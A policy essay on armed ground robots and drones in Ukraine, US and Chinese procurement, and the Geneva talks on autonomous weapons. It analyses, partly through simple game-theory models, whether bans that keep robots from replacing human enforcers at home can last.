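Armed ground robots have had less success. Russian sources reported that 28 Ukrainian robots carrying grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges attacked near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). No soldiers went with them, and Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

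This defeat is weak evidence that such robots would fail at home. Protesters do not have attack drones, so a machine that lasts ten minutes at Lyman might hold a city square for days. But Ukraine still relies on people for crowd control. On 2 November, Farrell photographed National Guard troops near Kyiv blocking protesters from a house that held detained conscripts.

Ground robots that drive themselves are very new. The Ukrainian company Tencore says its AI drove robots along a 17-hour front-line route for the Achilles brigade (Katola 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). The company calls this a world first, though in November it had said only "maybe" about an earlier mission. *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*, from the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a trip of nearly 20 km. If this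 was the same trip, the average speed was little more than 1 km an hour, including any stops. If self-driving was still new in late 2026, human operators presumably steered nearly all of October's missions.

Autonomy has gone further in the air. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly uses AI to choose targets, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). An earlier paper from the same Harvard group, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), also describes the Turkish Kargu-2, which fighters used in Libya and which can identify individual people by face recognition. But governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether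 anyone has used the fully autonomous modes in combat.

The best-documented use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran was software that proposes targets for people to approve. ARI reports that the software let US forces strike faster than human planners could have alone, and that the same operations produced documented targeting errors.

Wartime figures should be treated with caution. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 of these robots in 2026, but its General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022.

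### What the United States has and what it plans to buy

US announcements mix machines in service with machines officials hope to buy. The table separates the two, using a Pentagon statement reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) and figures from Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

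| System | Number | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drones for the Middle East | Over 1,300 | Delivered |
| Uncrewed boats and submarines for the Middle East | Over 100 | Delivered |
| Counter-drone systems for the Middle East | Over 24,000 | Delivered |
| Small attack drones, first Drone Dominance contest | About 30,000 | Ordered |
| Small attack drones, second contest | About 60,000 | Purchase planned |
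| Drone Dominance as a whole | Over 200,000 | Goal for 2027 |

About 94% of the systems delivered to the Middle East defend against drones and would be of little use in a coup. The attack drones explode on impact, so a leader could use them to terrify a city but not to police it. Most of what the Pentagon is buying is therefore poorly suited to replacing human enforcers, although software for controlling large groups of attack drones could also help control other robots.

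The Pentagon's plans are far larger than its deliveries. In October, Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. The 2027 budget request has $53.6 billion for this effort:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
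| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Staff and supporting systems | 4.3 |

The $4.5 billion for software matters most for the risk of a coup, because the software could let fewer people run a robot force.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is in charge of the effort, would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. That comparison overstates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all uncrewed efforts for the first time, including training and maintenance, so at least some of the money used to appear elsewhere in the budget.

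Hegseth also wants roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with the regular request. Congress might not slow the deployment of robots by refusing the extra money. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the department would give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

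Pentagon programmes can also fall behind schedule without anyone trying to delay them. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous machines within two years under its Replicator initiative. By 2025 the initiative lacked steady funding and a permanent place in the department, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year (Defense One, 2026). Budget requests are therefore a poor way to predict how many robots will be in service.

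### China's army and police

China has shown many military robots in public, but reveals little about which ones its troops use. The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues lists examples of AI-enabled military systems and their status, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. Its three Chinese entries are a patrol ship, an aircraft that releases swarms of drones, and a chatbot for commanders. All three had reached the demonstration stage, while several American, Russian and Turkish systems were already in service. The list is a selection, so China may well have deployed others.

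A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included four-legged "robot wolves", large underwater drones and uncrewed combat aircraft. The parade showed that these machines exist, but not that they work under fire or that the army has more than a few of them.

China's main advantage is in manufacturing, where its companies lead the world in drones and humanoid robots. A 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues reports that China and Russia set a target of 2028 to 2030 for starting to automate their armed forces on a large scale.

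Chinese police have experimented with robots for a decade. In 2016, Shenzhen's airport began using AnBot, a wheeled patrol robot with an electric-shock device that a human operator can trigger. In December 2024, officers in Wenzhou patrolled with a rolling, ball-shaped robot that its maker says can carry net guns and tear gas. In 2025, police in Shenzhen took humanoid robots on patrol, where the robots mostly waved at passers-by. None of these machines is known to use force without a human command, and the police have shown them only in small numbers.

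China's leaders have their own reasons to want more obedient enforcers. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it, though other units obeyed. But a Chinese robot police force would not help China win a war, so the United States would not need one to match China's military. The argument that the United States must keep pace with China applies to robots for fighting other armies.

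### Why falling behind could be dangerous

People who oppose slowing military robotics argue that numbers and speed decide battles. A formula from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War, gives a rough idea of how much numbers could matter:

strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

A side with half as many units needs each of them to be four times as effective to be equally strong.

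Suppose two equal armies each double their robots every year, and one robot is worth one soldier. An army that starts a year late has half as many robots as its rival, and one that starts two years late has a quarter as many. The table gives the rival's advantage in strength.

| Robots as a share of the rival's force | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
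| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.8 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |

A general slowdown weakens an army only slightly while robots are a small part of it, but much more later. Starting early does not avoid the later disadvantage, because the slower side's lag persists until it builds faster than its rival. The slower side could also make up the difference with soldiers or missiles. The formula assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy. This was untrue at Lyman, where drones destroyed robots that may never have come within range of a target.

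ARI accepts that AI can sort through more data than human analysts and help commanders act before the enemy does. Its strongest military argument for autonomy is that an autonomous robot can finish its mission if the enemy jams the radio link, while a remote-controlled one becomes useless. A rule that a human must order every shot could therefore be a serious disadvantage in a war against China. It would matter much less in an American city, where the government is unlikely to face jamming on that scale.

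Time lost to a pause would be hard to recover. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories only if they expect steady orders, and that one-time payments do not create that expectation. Nearly a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time defence package, the government had committed only half the money. If manufacturers waited for a two-year pause to end before starting factories that take two years to build, mass production would begin after four years instead of two.

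Armed forces also learn by building and testing. In the first Drone Dominance contest, 24% of drones reached 10 km. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km, according to Harper. The two groups are not directly comparable, but armed forces that paused for a year would miss two rounds of such improvement.

Finally, a country with a wide lead in military robots might win concessions without fighting. China could threaten to land robots on Taiwan at little risk to its own soldiers, and Taiwan's allies might decide that resistance was hopeless. Supporters of delay want to protect democracy, but a foreign army could take away a democratic country's freedom, just as its own president could. Nuclear weapons make conquest of the United States very unlikely even if it falls behind in robots, so allies without such weapons have more to lose from an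 American delay.

### Arguments for going slower

The military benefits depend on the robots working, and AI can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images, was at first trained only on data from the Middle East. ARI recounts that the system was of little use when Russia invaded Ukraine, until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. An enemy can also cause failures by corrupting training data or changing how objects look. By putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, researchers have made an image-recognition system mistake it for a speed limit sign.

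Human supervision may not prevent these failures. ARI gives the example of Patriot air-defence missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, and shot down a British Tornado jet. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act deliberately before they could fire. In a second accident, a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft.

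These failures are a good reason to test weapons before buying large numbers of them. ARI wants Congress to require such tests before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Congress could require the unsuitable uses to include domestic crowd control. Testing would slow some purchases, but an army that skips it may end up with thousands of robots it cannot trust. The argument weakens as the technology improves, because a robot's earlier failures are no reason to hold it back once it works reliably.

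Escalation is a separate danger, which more reliable robots would only partly reduce. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. They also describe how uncertainty contributes to an arms race. Governments do not know how useful these weapons are, so they overspend to avoid having too few, and may look for a conflict in which to test them.

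Robots could also make wars easier to start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) argue that if fewer soldiers die, leaders face less political backlash for attacking a weak country, and small clashes between strong countries become more likely and may escalate. Sháněl similarly argues in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier* (2026) that a government has to answer to the public for a war when soldiers come home in coffins. He concedes that robots can save soldiers' lives, and that human soldiers also panic and commit atrocities.

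The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect, but a case from 2011 is suggestive. The Obama administration told Congress that the air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law on undeclared wars, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. If a president can use that argument for aircraft with pilots, the argument will be easier to make for robots.

The danger that robots make wars more likely does not give the United States a strong reason to slow down alone. If only one side holds back, its rival still has robots that make it easier to go to war, and may be more tempted to attack a weaker opponent. The danger of more wars is a better argument for limits that both sides accept, though whether they would keep to them is a separate problem.

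The 2024 paper also recommends a narrower measure than a slowdown, in which a substantial number of people stay on the battlefield and robots work alongside them. War would then still put some soldiers' lives at risk. The army would also keep many soldiers who could refuse an illegal order at home, which a cap on robots alone would not guarantee. But it would forgo some of the savings in lives and money that robots are supposed to bring.

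### Keeping war robots out of domestic use

If the United States can keep its war robots from being used at home, it can protect the power of refusal without slowing its armed forces. Otherwise, a general slowdown becomes much easier to defend, despite the military drawbacks. Four kinds of barrier to domestic use are available, and each has some precedent in other equipment or in rules for human soldiers.

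| Barrier | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic lock | No-fly zones in consumer drones | Whoever controls the software can remove it |
| Separate command | German limits on soldiers at home | A president may command both forces |
| No crowd-control equipment | Ban on tear gas in war | Guns can also clear a square |
| Storage apart from key components | Swiss army ammunition | Storekeepers may obey the leader |

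DJI used geofencing for years to keep its drones away from airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025, it replaced most of these locks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. The government could remove geographic locks from its own robots just as easily, unless a court or Congress controlled those locks.

A lock that relies on satellite navigation also creates a weakness in war, because an enemy could shut down a robot in the Pacific by faking signals that place it in the United States. It would be safer to lock robots while they are in the country and unlock them when they leave. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so such a system is feasible, but those codes protect against theft and rogue officers and do not restrain a president.

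Robots might also perform badly in the United States, as Maven did in Ukraine, if nobody had trained them for American conditions. Congress could forbid the armed forces to train combat software on data from American streets and crowds. This would gain some time, but the Maven case suggests that developers could correct the problem once they had the data.

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). With several component headquarters, more officers could object to an illegal order, but all would still answer to the president.

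Congress could require the new command to get its approval before transferring robots to Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for the US homeland. Germany has a stronger rule for human soldiers. Its constitution allows the government to use them against armed insurgents only under narrow conditions, and either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can end the deployment. The American rule would restrain a president only if the officers running the transfers obeyed the law.

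The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use it domestically. A robot built for foreign battlefields therefore has little lawful use for tear gas. There are also few military reasons to equip it with a Taser or a device that ties people up. Congress could ban this crowd-control equipment on combat robots, except in units that guard prisoners of war, with almost no loss of fighting power.

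The ban on less-lethal weapons would have to cover ammunition and mounts, because many grenade launchers can also fire tear gas. It would leave a robot army with only lethal weapons, making it harder to use against crowds at home. Some of the people who maintain and launch the robots might agree to send them against a peaceful march with tear gas but refuse to send them with machine guns. The ban would be a much smaller obstacle to a leader willing to kill protesters.

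**Storage.** Switzerland lets soldiers keep their service rifles at home, but in 2007 it decided to stop issuing them ammunition to keep there. A robot army could similarly store its robots in one place and their batteries, warheads or control software in another, run by a different agency. A leader would then need more people's help to assemble a force. The US Army already keeps equipment for whole brigades in Europe, Kuwait and South Korea, and it could store most of its combat robots abroad too. Bringing thousands of machines back across an ocean would take time and many people, some of whom might refuse or warn others.

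Arms control has used storage rules before. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 in active units and the rest in designated storage sites. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. The army could evade a cap on robots at its American bases in a similar way, so the cap should also count robots in contractors' warehouses and those held by other federal agencies.

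### The price of a cap at home

A cap combined with locked storage would delay the army's response to a foreign crisis only if releasing the robots took longer than arranging to move them. If officials can do both at once, the added delay is:

delay = max(0, release time − transport preparation time)

Suppose it takes three days to get unlock codes for the robots from officials in two branches of government. The lock adds no delay if loading a ship takes a week, but if aircraft are ready in one day, the robots leave two days late. Congress could let the army keep a small unlocked stock for emergencies, provided it was well below the number of robots that could replace human enforcers. Nobody knows that number, so the limit on the stock would have to allow for a large error.

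Counter-drone systems should be exempt, because bases and airports may need them within seconds and they are poorly suited to controlling people. Attack drones are harder to classify. They cannot make arrests, but a few thousand could kill the leaders of an opposition movement or frighten soldiers who were thinking of refusing orders. They should count towards the cap when they are armed and ready to fly.

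Limiting autonomy at home would harm military readiness more than limiting the number of robots, because soldiers have to practise with the systems they will use in war. An operator who has only ever controlled one robot will be badly prepared to supervise fifty. The army could allow training with autonomous systems at designated ranges, using dummy warheads. The Pentagon has already held its Drone Dominance contests at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Carson in Colorado. However, the software for controlling fifty robots would still be in the country, and copying it is much easier than moving fifty robots.

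## Whether restraint by one side lasts

A country that delays its robots may have to do so without a matching promise from its rivals. A government is likely to abandon such unilateral restraint once the drawbacks become serious. Delaying military robots can greatly weaken a country against rivals that keep deploying them, while the drawbacks of delaying police robots are about the same whatever rivals do.

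### Two games

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to deploy military robots or hold back. The table uses invented numbers to show one country's payoffs. The other country's payoffs are symmetrical.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country deploys | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If the rival deploys, the country gets 1 by deploying and 0, the worst result in the table, by holding back. Deploying is better in both cases, so both countries deploy and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

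Policing is different because a robot patrol in Shenzhen does not make Chicago less safe. If a country values keeping its police human at 3 and deploying police robots at 2, whatever its rival does, it will hold back without any agreement. A country that cares more about the public-safety benefits might reverse those values, and would then deploy even if every other country held back. In practice, the rival's choice matters slightly, because a large police-robot market there would give the rival's manufacturers orders and experience that its army could use.

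However, assigning a single payoff to "the country" leaves out a conflict of interest within it. Most citizens may gain from keeping human enforcers, while the president would gain from replacing them. A domestic ban is therefore more likely to fail because of pressure at home than because of anything China does.

The two games become linked if a government can turn its military robots on its own people. Suppose this danger lowers a country's payoff from owning a large robot army by x. Deploying is then worth 4 − x against a restrained rival and 1 − x against one that deploys. If x is greater than 1, holding back is better in both cases, and neither country has a reason to start an arms race. But the leader who would command the robots may also make the decision, and that leader need not count x as a loss. Barriers such as locked storage protect the public, but by making x smaller they also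 make a robot army more attractive to own.

Unilateral restraint has sometimes lasted even in military matters. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts eight days later. Neither side had inspectors, and US officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, but the United States never brought most of the weapons back. It had little use for them as the Cold War ended. Restraint is harder to sustain with robots because armies expect to need them.

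### How soon a rival notices cheating

Countries face each other year after year, so each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose both hold back at first, and each will deploy permanently once it catches the other deploying. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, and k the number of rounds before the rival notices cheating.

A country that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A country that cheats gets 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

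3 ≥ 4(1 − d^k) + d^k

which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3.

| Rounds before the rival notices (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Even an impatient government will keep its promise if cheating comes to light within a year, but if detection takes ten years, a government will keep its promise only if it cares about next year almost as much as this one.

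The weight d must also account for the chance that the agreement survives until the next round. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.9, but sees a 20% chance each year that the agreement will collapse for reasons other than cheating, has an effective d of 0.72. That is just enough to deter cheating if the rival notices it after three years, but too little if the rival takes four. Rivals therefore have less to lose by cheating on a country whose bans rarely outlast an election, which makes that country a poor partner.

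The threshold rises with the reward for cheating. If the reward for deploying alone were 10 instead of 4, d would have to be at least 0.78 with detection after one round and 0.92 after three. In the model, there is always a next round, but a country that secretly built enough robots to win a war outright would not have to worry about punishment.

Permanent punishment is also dangerous when governments make mistakes. If one side takes a remote-controlled drone for an autonomous one, both end up in an arms race that neither chose. A rule that allowed time for explanations, or for a limited response, would make such mistakes less harmful, but it would also give a side that really was cheating more time to build its weapons.

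### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

An agreement could limit how many robots an army has or how much they do without an operator. The number of robots is hard to check because they are small and a warehouse can hold thousands. Their autonomy is even harder to check because a software update can change it overnight.

Inspectors could ask to read the software, but an army will not want to show a rival how its robots recognise targets, since the rival could learn to fool them. The inspectors would also need some way to confirm that the program they read is the one installed on the robots, and the army could install a different one after they leave.

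Testing the robots would help only a little, because a drone may ask for permission in every test and still have an autonomous mode that switches on when it loses its radio link. Armies have a legitimate reason to want such a mode, since it protects against jamming. Many drones that are remote-controlled in peacetime could therefore become autonomous in the first hour of a war. In the model, k might last until the fighting starts, when it is too late for a threat of punishment to deter anyone.

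Inspectors could detect violations in a large arsenal by checking a small sample. If 1% of an army's 100,000 drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who checked 100 drones at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But sampling works only if they can recognise the software and choose from every drone the army owns, including those it has hidden.

An agreement would be easier to check if it limited things that people can see or count, such as armed robots in declared depots, weapon mounts, or the number of machines one operator directs in a military exercise. Armies could also give a neutral body a cryptographic hash of each day's command logs, which is a short code computed from their contents. The armies could keep the logs secret, and in a dispute investigators could use the hash to tell whether anyone had altered them since. Investigators would learn nothing from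 the hashes about robots that an army left out of the system.

Breaches of a domestic ban are usually easier to find. Police use robots in public, where residents can film them, and defence lawyers can demand records in court. But under the Massachusetts bill, police reports would be published only once a year, so the public might learn of a breach more than a year after it happened. In a country without a free press, the public might never find out.

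### The Geneva talks

States have pursued the main attempt at an international agreement since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. A week-long review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

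The conference followed several years of preparation. In 2023, states asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", a standard nearly as flexible as the Pentagon's. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 did. That month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

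Supporters then looked very strong at the UN General Assembly. On 29 October, 163 countries in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

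Support for a treaty is weaker than the vote suggests, because the resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. Around 100 countries backed them at the November conference, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

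Russia did most of the blocking. The convention's members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can veto a proposal. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over when observers such as the European Union could speak. The same dispute had caused two smaller meetings the week before to end without adopting their agendas, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

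*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave way on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and matches the news reports on the result. By about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty and referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the draft by half past three.

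**The United States** also opposes binding rules. Like Russia, it says that existing law is sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). At the conference, it proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. US diplomats did, however, object to Russia's conditions for observers. Two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

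**China's** position is less clear. It was not among the five countries that voted no in October, though it had earlier declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI. Since 2018 it has said that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started, so almost any drone with an off switch would be legal. China can therefore support a ban in public without giving up anything its army is likely to want.

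These positions fit the military game fairly well. The countries keenest on a treaty, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, are not in a robot arms race. Several of those resisting make advanced weapons, face a dangerous neighbour, or both. But the model does not explain everything. If the great powers preferred mutual restraint to an arms race, they should at least want to discuss how to check each other. Russia's refusal to negotiate at all suggests that it expects to gain from these weapons even if its rivals have them, or does not believe anyone would comply.

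### Ways around the veto

The experts, whose mandate runs to 2028, must agree by consensus, so Russia and the United States will have another chance to veto at the end. Even if the experts agree, new rules would take time to enter into force. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years, as did its latest protocol, adopted in 2003. At that pace, rules agreed in late 2028 would take effect around 2031. The convention also has no inspectors, so a new protocol would do little to help rivals notice cheating sooner.

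Supporters have other routes:

- Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a negotiating conference open to all states. That takes 65 countries, and Stop Killer Robots counts 66 members that are ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Some of them might not do so against the wishes of Washington. The article also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so Russia could claim a veto there as well.
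- Willing countries could write a treaty of their own, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare for this.
- The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. It cannot force any country to join the result.

A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would barely change what those countries gain or lose by deploying military robots. It might still influence them by making the weapons disreputable. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it barely used antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

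The landmine treaty also shows how restraint can end. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept to it for more than a decade, and in some cases two, but left because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Countries on Russia's border would probably treat a robot treaty the same way.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cites blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before armies had widely used them, as evidence of the value of acting early. The timing probably helped. But armies have much more to gain from cheating on a ban on autonomous drones. An army that gives up blinding lasers still has many other ways to disable enemy soldiers, whereas one that gives up autonomous drones may be unable to fight when its radio links fail.

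### A promise between Trump and Xi

The United States and China may find it easier to make a deal without the other 126 members. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported one such understanding in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published the day before the Geneva conference ended. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

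It is unclear how much the agreement between Trump and Xi covers. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as applying to major strikes and adds that neither government has explained how it will work. A general launching a thousand autonomous drones would count as human involvement, so both armies could keep the promise and still deploy everything they now plan to. The agreement's main value is that officials could build on it, for example by agreeing how many machines one operator may direct and by inviting observers to an exercise.

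### Treaties on war do not cover police

None of these talks would directly prevent a government from using robots on its own people. The Geneva convention is part of the law of war. States extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Police could therefore use a robot against demonstrators even if the law of war barred the country's army from using the same robot against enemy soldiers.

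A strong protocol on autonomous weapons might indirectly leave leaders with fewer robots to turn on the public. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest by type of target, place and duration. If armies obeyed such rules, they would have fewer robots suited to attacking a crowd. A weaker protocol that only required commanders to use judgment would not have that effect.

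Supporters of delay at home have little reason to wait for an agreement in Geneva, since a domestic ban does not need Russia's consent. The failure in November is good evidence that countries will not soon reach a binding agreement to slow military robotics in general, but it is much weaker evidence that Massachusetts or Germany could not keep a domestic ban.

### How a ban wears away at home

A domestic ban has to survive every election, crime wave and emergency until robots are ready. In the earlier example, a ban from the end of 2027 to the end of 2036 gained two years, both after 2034. The next table shows how a constant yearly risk of repeal changes that gain.

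| Yearly risk of repeal | Chance the ban lasts until the end of 2034 | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24 months |
| 5% | 70% | 16 months |
| 10% | 48% | 10 months |
| 20% | 21% | 4 months |

Even a modest risk of repeal removes more than half the benefit. The real loss may be larger, because many more people will want to repeal the ban once the robots work well. A ban that starts later faces fewer elections before it begins to matter, but by then more police departments and companies will oppose it. It is probably better to pass the ban early and make repeal slow, for instance by requiring votes in two successive legislatures, much as some states do for constitutional amendments.

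If voters learn what the robots can do, understand the danger and still want them, a democracy should repeal its ban. The worry is that a ban will be dropped in a panic or lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

**Crime** has already led cities to relax limits on police technology. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. After killings rose, the city council allowed it again, with conditions, in July 2022. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had then received live facial-recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, despite those conditions. New York police gave up their robot dog in 2021. Eric Adams, a former police captain who had campaigned on crime, became mayor in 2022 and brought robot dogs back in 2023.

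Public anger can also support limits, as it did when San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote on lethal robots within a week. But that anger was a response to news that police might soon have robots that kill. A ban that has worked for eight years produces no such news, and its opponents can cite each murder of an officer as a new argument against it.

Emergencies are the most likely excuse for exceptions to a robot ban. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and moved several emergency powers into ordinary law when it ended two years later. An emergency exception to a robot ban could become permanent in the same way. Police would bring in robots for a few weeks after a terrorist attack, then argue that withdrawing them would be reckless.

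South Africa's constitution is a useful model. The National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60%, and none can last more than three months. Legislators could apply the same rule to the use of robots and also require the police to return them between emergencies. That would make it harder for a governing party to prolong an exception alone, unless it held a very large majority.

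Lobbying will grow with the market. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies. If each bought two robots at $75,000, the price of a robot dog today, sales would come to $2.7 billion. The prospect of such sales could end robot makers' support for bans on armed robots. Repeal would benefit a few firms and police unions that follow the subject closely, while the danger of a coup is spread over everyone, including the many people who never think about it.

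Lobbyists can weaken restrictions on armed robots without a full repeal by asking for exceptions, first for less-lethal weapons, then for school shootings, then for serving warrants on dangerous suspects. Each request may be reasonable by itself. A limit on the total number of armed robots, separate from the list of permitted uses, would stop the exceptions from adding up to a robot police force.

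**Expiry dates** can end a restriction without any decision. In 2019, California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. The ban lapsed at the start of 2023 because legislators did not renew it. The federal ban on assault weapons ended the same way in 2004, after ten years. Before it began, manufacturers had built up large stocks of guns and magazines, and these stayed legal. With robots, the larger danger is that stockpiles could be deployed when a ban expires.

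### Signs that a delay is failing

A ban can fail long before anyone repeals it. Most early signs of failure also have an innocent explanation, so a watchdog needs to know what to check next.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The government extends an emergency exception more than once | The emergency is real | Whether police return the robots when it ends |
| Exceptions account for more and more robot use | There are more armed standoffs | Use per standoff, not total use |
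| Reports on robot use arrive late or omit details | The agency is short of staff | Command logs, inspected by an outside auditor |
| Police hire fewer officers and more robot operators | Recruitment is difficult | How many robots each operator directs |
| No renewal bill exists a year before the ban expires | Safeguards are ready | Published test results |
| Police join the army's exercises with autonomous robots | They are planning for disasters | Who gives the orders, and against whom |
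| A rival army practises with very large groups of robots | It is testing a few prototypes | Factory output and depots |

The ratio of robots to operators deserves the closest attention. If ten operators could run 200 armed robots, only ten people could refuse an order, even if the department followed every rule on weapons and purchases.

Legislators can decide in advance how to respond to signs that a ban is failing. A second extension of an emergency exception could automatically trigger a public hearing, and a missing report could suspend an agency's permission to use armed robots until the agency files it. These responses should not depend on the president or the police chief, who may be the reason the ban is failing.

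A rival's behaviour should affect limits on military robots and limits on police robots differently. If China deploys a large robot army, the United States may have good reason to loosen limits on its own robot forces abroad, but it would have no new reason to let robots police Chicago. Putting the two sets of limits in separate sections of the law would make it harder for a government to use a change in one as an excuse to drop the other.
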